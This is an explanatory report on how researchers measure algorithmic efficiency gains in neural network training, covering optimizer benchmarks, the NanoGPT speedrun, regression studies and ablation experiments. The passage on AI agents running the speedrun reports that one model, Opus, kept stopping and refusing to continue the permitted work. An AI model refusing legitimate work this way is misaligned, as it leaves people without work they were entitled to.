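Most papers on new optimizers skip this kind of test and plot the new method's training curve next to an older one's, usually after the new method's inventors have tuned both. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* shows that a minor change to the network can reverse such a comparison. On a standard image classifier, the older Nesterov optimizer had an error of 3.8% and AdamW had 4.1%. After a small change to the stride in the network's last block, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Adding a short warm-up of the learning rate brought Nesterov back to 3.8%. Without the warm-up, a paper that tested only the modified network would have reported a large but misleading advantage for AdamW.

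Giving every workload the same settings does not avoid the problem either. For each of four optimizers, the same paper tried 100 combinations of settings on eight workloads. Every combination did at least 16.9% worse on at least one workload than the best combination for that workload.

The planned length of a run also affects how soon it reaches a given loss, because the learning rate comes down late in the schedule. Suppose two runs use the same method, but one is scheduled for 50,000 steps and the other for 100,000. The second might not reach the first one's final loss until step 80,000 or 90,000. Anyone who thought the two curves came from different methods would report a false speedup of 1.6 to 1.8 times. In a contest with a fixed target, entrants can design each schedule to end at the target, which removes most of this error.

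*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports AlgoPerf's next round, which tested 13 self-tuning entries on newer GPUs and added a language model as a ninth workload. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. Second place went to AdEMAMix, which was also set up for the wrong training length. It adds a second, slower running average to AdamW and phases it in gradually. Its entrants set the phase-in to 500,000 steps, but the workloads lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000. The second average was therefore never fully phased in, and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the second average came twelfth.

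In the same round, rankings still depended on the threshold. Muon, the optimizer that IBM tested in its 2026 speech model, came sixth but would have come first if every target had been 12% easier. Easing targets by the same percentage also shortens training by different amounts on different tasks. With targets 10% easier, the baseline optimizer reached the target in about 5% of its original time for predicting advertising clicks, but about 75% for language modelling.

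### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented contest for language models is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open community project run by the programmer Keller Jordan. According to *modded-nanogpt*, a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, entrants must use eight H100 GPUs to train a network to a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The target matches Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants may change the network as well as the optimizer.

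The starting time of 45 minutes is based on Karpathy's May 2024 run, corrected for faster chips. The run took 90 minutes on the previous generation, according to Ecosyste.ms. Without the correction, the contest would have begun with a twofold gain from hardware.

| Date | Record | Gain over the first |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
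| By February 2026 | 95.2 seconds | 28 |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | 35 |

The last figure comes from a post by Wang (2026) on the social network X. The contest is always open to new entries, so the record may well have been beaten since.

Overall, the training time halved about every five months, but it halved roughly every two months until January 2025 and every 14 months after that. Part of the early speedup was catching up, because the starting point was a 2019 network design and entrants could add improvements that other developers already used.

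*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the changes that had brought the time down to three minutes. Among them were:

- a newer way of encoding the position of each word
- extra connections that let signals skip layers
- attention limited to nearby text at first and widened during training
- 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer
- the Muon optimizer.

The list includes both algorithmic improvements and engineering ones, such as the 8-bit arithmetic. However, rough estimates of the FLOP used in each record, made with the help of AI models, suggest that engineering contributed little. The number of operations fell almost as fast as the training time, so everything else accounts for a speedup of only about 1.1-fold. Karpathy's code was already very efficient, so there was less to gain from engineering than in DAWNBench.

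### From records to a yearly rate

A 30-fold reduction in FLOP over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026 is about 1.6-fold a year, close to the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply for training runs of this size. But the contest had been running for only two years, and the same reduction over that period is more than fivefold a year.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The lower rate treats Karpathy's 2024 run as a stand-in for the methods of 2019, which is reasonable for the network design. The higher rate describes how fast a crowd of enthusiasts can improve one small training run, including with tricks that work only for that run. The lower rate, 1.6, is better for forecasting the field, though it excludes gains from better training data because the contest keeps the text fixed. Including more efficient use of data might raise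 it to about 2.2, but that number is much less certain because OpenAI never fully described GPT-2's training.

Karpathy estimates that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level has fallen 2.5-fold a year. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he puts the original training at about $43,000 and his own run, which scores slightly higher on a set of 22 tests, at $73. The total fall is 600-fold in seven years. Like DAWNBench's figures, it partly reflects cheaper hardware. If the cost of a computing operation fell about tenfold over the period, the remaining 60-fold gain comes to 1.8-fold a year, which still includes the effect of better data.

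### Muon and the question of scale

Muon is the speedrun's best-known product. Like most optimizers, it keeps a running average of recent adjustments. For each layer, this average is a matrix M, and some directions in it are usually much stronger than others. Muon evens them out by replacing M with

O = M (MᵀM)^(−1/2)

so that every direction gets a step of the same size. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon approximates it by repeating a short formula that contains only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. AdamW still handles the parameters that don't form suitable matrices, including the tables that list numbers for each word.

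SourcePulse's *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan*, a summary of the project, reports that Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each example as Adam. That claim applies to a small network in a contest where many people had tuned Muon. Wen and colleagues ran a better test in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, tuning each optimizer carefully. They found that the best matrix-based optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues' summary of the results, Muon did best on shorter runs, but SOAP and Kron overtook it on longer ones.

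If that trend continues, Muon is a scale-dependent innovation whose gain shrinks as compute grows, but four network sizes are not much to extrapolate from. Developers use Muon for large models. *Aster* (2026), a paper on an AI research system, reports its use in the Chinese language model Kimi K2. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but not how much compute it saves.

The 2026 AlgoPerf round also showed that Muon's advantage depends on tuning. Kasimbeg and colleagues tested several optimizers with 100 combinations of settings each and scored them by how far inside the time limit they reached the targets. The scores relied partly on projections of unfinished runs. With the best settings for each workload, Muon scored 1.97 and the baseline, NAdamW, scored 1.51. With one combination for all nine workloads, Muon fell to 0.93, slightly behind the baseline's 0.99. Two contest entries using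 Muon scored 0.28 and 0.42, and most of the gap came from the second entry's better settings rather than its faster code.

The gains from refining Muon seem to shrink with scale too. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) tests a variant against two versions of Muon. The variant reached the same final loss as the better version at each size in 9.0% fewer steps on the smallest GPT-2, 4.1% fewer on the next size up and 3.8% fewer on a network with 600 million parameters. On the 600-million-parameter network, training with the variant took about 4% longer than with ordinary Muon for the same number of tokens. If the better version at that size runs as fast as ordinary Muon, the variant saves almost no time. The two larger comparisons used only one run each, so the decline is uncertain.

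Papers also disagree about whether a speedrun record is a fair comparison for a new optimizer. One of the contest's tracks counts steps instead of seconds. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) reports 2,635 steps on it, against a record of 2,690 in July 2026, and argues that a record many people have tuned is a harder test than a baseline the inventors set up themselves. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) warns that the later records were heavily tuned for Muon, which puts any other optimizer at a disadvantage. Both points are right, so a 2% improvement on such a record is hard to interpret.

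The rest of the speedrun's gains seem to shrink less than Muon's as networks grow. Training curves from the contest's repository show savings for a network with 1.5 billion parameters that are only slightly smaller than at 124 million. However, Jordan has said some of the changes are unlikely to scale, and the largest language models have far more than 1.5 billion parameters.

### Records set by AI systems

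AI systems have started to set speedrun records. Aster cut the time by 1.6%, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, after eight rounds of attempts. It refined low-level GPU code and avoided repeated calculations, so the gain came mostly from engineering. Two earlier AI systems had cut the time by 0.9% and 1.3%. An AI system from the company Recursive also set the June 2026 record, cutting the time by 3% from 79.7 seconds.

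The company Prime Intellect ran AI agents on the speedrun for about 10,000 training runs. It reported that the agents were very good at searching through optimizers, tuning settings and combining known methods, but had difficulty coming up with new ideas and needed new records set by humans to keep improving. One model, Opus, kept stopping and refusing to continue, while another, Codex, never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

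## Statistical estimates from many published models

Retraining works only for networks that someone can rebuild, and the NanoGPT speedrun covers one small language model. Researchers can use far more evidence by collecting published results from hundreds of models and fitting a formula that predicts each model's performance from its size or compute, its training data and its date. If later models tend to do better than earlier ones with the same resources, researchers attribute the difference to better methods.

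Estimating progress from published models takes few resources and can cover a decade of work at many scales. The drawback is that compute, data and methods all improved over the same years, and nobody varied them one at a time, so the statistical fit has to separate their effects.

### A scaling law with a date in it

For language models, the usual starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022. It predicts a model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

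L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* adds the date by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities, which grow exponentially with the year of publication, Y:

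N_eff = N · exp(g_N · (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · exp(g_D · (Y − Y₀))

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Y₀ is a reference year. If g_D is 0.7, a model published a year later gets about twice as much out of the same text, because exp(0.7) is about 2.

The halving time follows in two steps. Effective data doubles in ln 2 / g_D years, and effective parameters double in ln 2 / g_N years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

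doubling time of effective compute = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, and the actual compute needed to reach a fixed loss would halve in the same time.

The fit estimates g_D indirectly, by dividing the rate at which the data term shrinks each year by β, the exponent that describes how fast it shrinks with more data. Underestimating β therefore overstates the rate of progress. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date, and that a gain is the same at every amount of compute.

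### Image classifiers and the nine-month halving time

Erdil and Besiroglu developed this approach in 2022 for ImageNet. They predicted accuracy instead of loss:

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and d has the same form as c, with data in place of compute. Because the two terms are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The halving time for compute is ln 2 × α_compute / α_year, which is about eight months with the fitted values α_compute = 0.154 and α_year = 0.159. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

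Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset covers more than a hundred published classifiers and extends one that Neil Thompson and colleagues compiled for a 2020 study of deep learning's use of computing power. That study found that progress in several fields, including translation, relied heavily on growing compute. Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three networks from each paper. They left out networks designed by automated architecture search, which seems to exclude EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold gain.

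Nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to AlexNet's accuracy being too easy a target, but their formula still gives 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's. The gap may just be noise, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

The formula also gives implausible answers for small budgets. Its coefficients imply that by 2022 a network could reach 60% accuracy with about a 65,000th of AlexNet's compute. That is fewer than 6 million operations per image, even with a single pass through ImageNet. Training ShuffleNet, a network that uses very little compute, takes about 400 million per image. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside the range of their data.

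### Why the target level matters

How much algorithms seem to matter depends on the accuracy target, ranging from very little for an easy target to nearly everything for a hard one. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, this happens because the data term caps accuracy. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images and the methods of 2012, no amount of compute would raise accuracy above about 86%. The methods of 2022 raise that cap to about 88%. By the same coefficients, reaching 84% would have taken roughly 400 million times AlexNet's compute in 2012 but only about 50 times in 2022, so the compute required halved every five months. The higher cap hardly changes the compute needed to reach 60%, which is far below both caps.

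However, the rise in the ceiling comes from a coefficient that Erdil and Besiroglu couldn't distinguish from zero. If the ceiling hadn't risen, the formula would give the same halving time for every target below it. The argument that the target matters is sound, but the tenfold range they calculate for its effect is weakly supported.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that a regression doesn't require choosing a target level of performance, because it averages over many levels. But it needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and it assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

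### Dividing the credit between algorithms and compute

The share of the total improvement that came from algorithms depends on how fast compute grew as well as on the halving time. Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose a formula predicts 60% accuracy for an old network, 70% with its successor's compute, 68% with its successor's methods and 80% with both. Compute gets credit for 10 of the 20 points if it changes first and 12 if it changes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 11 points, which leaves 9 for algorithms. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average over.

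| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ViT-e and BiT-L are later, very large networks trained on many more images than ImageNet contains. Across all the pairs of models Erdil and Besiroglu compared, algorithms account for 25–70% of the improvement and compute for roughly 30–55%. They conclude that algorithms and compute have been about equally important.

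Algorithms account for a smaller share of the estimated improvement in the later comparisons because compute and training data grew so much. This isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed down, since the formula assumes a constant rate. The available data were too limited to estimate a changing one.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Erdil and Besiroglu then worked with Anson Ho and others to gather results for more than 400 models on three standard text datasets, two of them from Wikipedia. For 231 of these models, they had the loss, size, amount of training data and date. They tested each of about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version omits the irreducible loss term because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

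The published paper pools results from many versions of the formula and gives a halving time of about eight months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The preferred version alone gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The March 2024 preprint has a narrower headline interval, 5 to 14 months, but it covers only the preferred version and so leaves out the uncertainty about which formula to use.

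Intervals for halving times look narrower than the ranges of annual rates they imply. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls 2.8-fold a year. With a halving time of 22 months it falls 1.5-fold a year, and with one of 2 months, 64-fold. The team is sceptical of the fast end of the range.

A more direct check gave a slower rate of progress. The team looked at how much compute later language models needed to match two earlier ones. The compute needed halved about every 12 months in one case and every 17 months in the other, although each figure is based on only a handful of models.

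Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the pooled estimate implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, which later experiments have tried to account for. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. The dataset contains no example of even a 10,000-fold saving, partly because nobody trained very large models in 2014 for small modern models to match. The team doesn't claim that a tiny model with every modern technique could equal a huge old one.

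A Shapley value analysis attributes 5–40% of the improvement in language models to algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets. The fit also gives the Transformer a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 over the other designs in the dataset, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The gain in translation was much larger, at 61-fold, but it was measured against five LSTMs from 2014, while many of the recurrent networks in this dataset are newer.

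In the preferred version, nearly all the progress shows up as effective data rather than effective parameters. Cleaner training text raises effective data just as a better optimizer does, so the estimate covers both, although only the better optimizer is clearly algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the combination "software progress" and suggests that better data is the larger part of it.

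### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that all models of the same date were made with equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that methods vary in quality between developers, who decide how much compute and data to use partly based on that quality. The fitted estimates can then mix the effect of methods with that of compute and data.

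The error could go either way. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, as seems likely for the big laboratories, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of progress too low. But developers with better methods might use less data, because they can beat their rivals without more. In that case, the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of progress too high.

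Whitfill simulated the problem using the dates and dataset sizes of real models and setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In experiments that varied the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, β was about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the regression. The rate of progress is the yearly decline divided by β, so correcting β alone would make the rate about nine times lower. Since this is a rate of exponential growth, the halving time would rise from eight months to six years, and the yearly saving would fall from 2.8-fold to 1.12-fold.

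Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset. Mismatched text might also contribute, since a model trained on a huge number of web pages and tested on Wikipedia may gain less from its extra data than the formula predicts, which would lower β without any selection by developers. A six-year halving time is also hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons, which gave 12 and 17 months without using an estimate of β. The regression probably overstates progress, but by much less than a factor of nine.

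In an Epoch AI article, a member of the 2024 team largely concedes the objection, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". According to the article, a several-fold saving each year is still likely, partly because simpler comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions. Given how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's models, this gain implies a two- to fivefold saving each year.

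### Estimating the effect of compute separately

One way to reduce the bias is to measure the effect of compute only among models that share a recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this as part of a project to put language models on a single scale of capability. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so old and new models rarely have meaningful scores on the same test. Ho and colleagues linked the tests with the formula

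score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty value and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The estimates come from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both.

They then related capability to training compute:

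capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models trained with the same recipe, so better methods couldn't distort the estimate. With k fixed, they calculated b for every other model and measured how fast it rose. The compute needed falls each year by a factor of exp(yearly increase in b / k), which is about six for an average k of 0.168 and a yearly increase of 0.297.

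| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7–50 |

Ho and colleagues therefore give a range of 1- to 50-fold. The result is sensitive to k because k is in an exponent. If compute does little for capability, better methods must explain most of the improvement. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Whitfill's objection applies less to this method than to the 2024 regression, but the estimate of k is based on twelve models from one company.

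The sixfold figure comes from tracking the models that set records for capability. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the highest b, they found a ninefold saving per year, with a range of 3 to 40. The two groups differ because a developer with a very large budget can set a record using mediocre methods.

### Catch-up progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. This differs from progress at the frontier, which is the extent to which better methods raise the highest capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

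The method uses the Intelligence Index of the company Artificial Analysis, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, such as 30 points, it selects the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through their compute over time. The median slope is a 16-fold saving a year, and a weighted average of the slopes gives about 60-fold. MIRI's overall estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

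The 60-fold figure is fragile. The nine levels in the average have slopes ranging from 9-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest comes from six models released within seven months, and without that level the average would be about 25-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an example of how these slopes can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later, with far less compute by the available estimates. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its capability, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week.

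A critic commenting on the post thought the result depended on Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B. Without them the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other criticisms are harder to answer. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute during use. In one pair from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, a model from seven and a half months earlier, with a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

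Developers who are catching up can also use distillation, a method unavailable at the frontier, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Estimates of how soon a small group could reproduce today's best model should include such savings, because the larger model will already exist, but forecasts of the next record should not.

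| Study | Period | Measure | Counts as progress | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | ImageNet accuracy | Network design and training | 2.5-fold (1.4–10) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | Pre-training methods and data | 2.8-fold (1.5–64) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks | Also later training; no distilled models | 6-fold (1–50) |
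| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Also distillation | 16- to 60-fold |

The yearly factors in the first two rows are converted from halving times. They are lower partly because they exclude post-training, such as training a model to reason, which can raise benchmark scores a great deal while adding little to the recorded compute. The higher estimates therefore do not prove that progress accelerated after 2023.

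Definitions explain only part of the gap. Ho and colleagues also fitted lines at fixed levels of capability, much as MIRI did, and got a median of tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 400-fold. They put this analysis in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. MIRI replies that the analysis at least uses more models than the twelve behind the sixfold estimate.

Estimates also differ in the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results with the compute that 2024 methods could save while matching 2020 results. The two are equal only if the gain is the same at every scale. Fitting lines to the lowest-compute models at a fixed performance level measures the second quantity. In forecasts of the frontier, "effective compute" usually means the first, which nobody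 can observe directly because nobody trains a huge model with outdated methods.

Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's survey. Its best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI finds it somewhat reassuring that different approaches all point to fast progress. But the language-model studies rely heavily on the same public models and on Epoch AI's own estimates of their training compute, so an error in this shared data could affect several studies at once. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changed a developer's compute without changing its methods.

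## Experiments that remove or swap one innovation at a time

In an experiment, the same researchers train every model and decide what differs between them, which avoids the selection problem that Whitfill found in published results. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran the most detailed experiments of this kind on language models, to find out which innovations account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the statistical study of published models implies. Their paper came out in November 2025, and a later revision changed several of its numbers.

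### Replacing one component of a small Transformer

In the first experiments, Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They trained each network on web text, with 20 tokens per parameter, and tried at least three learning rates for each. They then measured the compute each network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. Such a model predicts text poorly, but 5.3 was the lowest loss that every network reached.

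| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each attention step | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | The 2017 Transformer's position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
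| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

No single change improved compute efficiency by as much as a factor of two. Some changes also have benefits that a FLOP count doesn't measure. RMSNorm and the newer schedules, for example, make training more stable.

### Why the separate gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues then reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together, producing a "Retro" Transformer close to the 2017 design. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern network was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer. Against an LSTM, the multiplied gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The two results aren't independent, because the 21.7 is the 3.55 multiplied by a roughly sixfold gap between the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, so it contains the same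 overestimate.

This is probably because the parts of a network suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform much worse than it did in the original. The extreme case was the ShuffleNet that couldn't learn at all without batch normalization.

The size of the effect depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across networks of many sizes, whereas the separate gains come from networks of one size. A footnote in the paper gives the combined gains from individual training curves as 2.7-fold over the Retro Transformer and 5.9-fold over the LSTM. On that basis, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain from the four changes by a factor of only 1.3.

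Other experiments differ on whether separate gains multiply when innovations are combined. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added layer normalization, rotary encoding and Flash Attention to a network with about 50 million parameters. The separate gains multiply to 3.65, and the combined gain was 3.48, so these changes hardly interfered with one another. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a much larger discrepancy. Six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and six years of better training text gave a 12-fold gain, which multiply to 44, but using both together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The product of separately published gains is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of their combined effect.

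### A gap that widens with compute

Even multiplied together, the gains at this small scale are far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues also include estimates from the literature for innovations they didn't test: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76-fold.

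They suspected that some innovations are worth more at larger scales. To test this, they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They plotted all the training curves against compute, kept the lowest loss that any network of a given design had reached at each budget, and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9. Then they fitted power laws to the points above 10^16 FLOP:

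Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Doubling the compute removes 6.2% of the Transformer's loss above the floor but only 4.5% of the LSTM's, so the compute gap between them grows as the loss falls. At the same loss of 5.3 as before, which is 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At 2.5 above the floor, it needs 29 times as much. Extending the lines to the compute of a notable model in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

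The gain as a function of compute, f(C), follows from the two fitted curves. Setting the LSTM's loss at C equal to the Transformer's loss at C / f(C) gives

39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 86.2 × (C / f(C))^(−0.093)

and solving for f(C) gives

f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = 0.00024 × C^0.28

With these exponents, the Transformer's gain is about 7 when the LSTM has 10^16 FLOP, 26 when it has 10^18 and 93 when it has 10^20. The gain also grows in Droppo and Elibol's speech curves, but with a power of 0.15 instead of 0.28.

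The other changes seem to shift the line without changing its slope much. The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, and a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent had nearly the same slope as one trained with AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues treat these gains as constant. But if the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, it would nearly double the modern recipe's advantage between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

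### Measured progress with no new algorithm

When an innovation's gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen as the reference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, gives an example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, a study that compares each year's models with an LSTM will find a further tenfold algorithmic gain between those years.

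Gundlach and colleagues do the same calculation with their fitted curves. They imagine developers who train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with about four times as much compute as the year before. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how badly a developer would do today with the methods of 2012. Forecasting how much next year's methods will improve on this year's requires a recent reference model, and extending a trend measured against an LSTM won't give that rate.

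### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

The other large scale-dependent gain in the study comes from choosing a better network size for a given amount of compute. A developer can use the same compute to train a large network on little text or a small one on a lot. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger network, with parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow about equally.

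For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

Later work traced the earlier mistake to small experiments, a fixed warm-up period and leaving embedding parameters (the numbers a model stores for each token) out of the parameter count. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) again found that counting those parameters explains a major part of the difference, this time in two-layer Transformers.

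Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Chinchilla loss formula, without training models. They assumed the formula was correct, used it to find the loss of a network sized by Kaplan's rule, and then worked out how much compute a better-sized network would need to reach the same loss.

By this calculation, the gain is close to 1 at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules nearly agree. It rises to 1.2 at 10^20, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. The mistake made almost no difference at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, which helps explain why it went uncorrected for two years.

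Counting all of this as historical progress has two problems. Nobody knows how closely developers followed Kaplan's rule, so their actual gain may have been different. The better rule also saves compute by using much more text, nearly nine times as much in the example above. This is a clear gain for a developer with plenty of data, but one who is short of data is partly trading data for compute.

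### Rebuilding the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results for a typical notable model of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
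| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the factors multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold in the statistical estimate. It falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data and tokenizers, which the total excludes, could account for most of this gap.

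On this account, algorithmic progress has mostly helped developers with large budgets. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring over ten years.

The total also depends on the direction of the comparison. The 3,360-fold gain is how much more compute the older methods would need to match a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM were the model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the same curves would give a gain of only about 600-fold.

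Coming within a factor of 6.5 of the historical total is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because Whitfill's objection suggests that the total of 22,000 could be much too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* raises a different puzzle. The reconstruction leaves out innovations that make long inputs practical, which are probably very important, so it should fall well short of the historical total. If it nearly reaches the total anyway, some part of the reconstruction may be too high.

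### How much the extrapolation can bear

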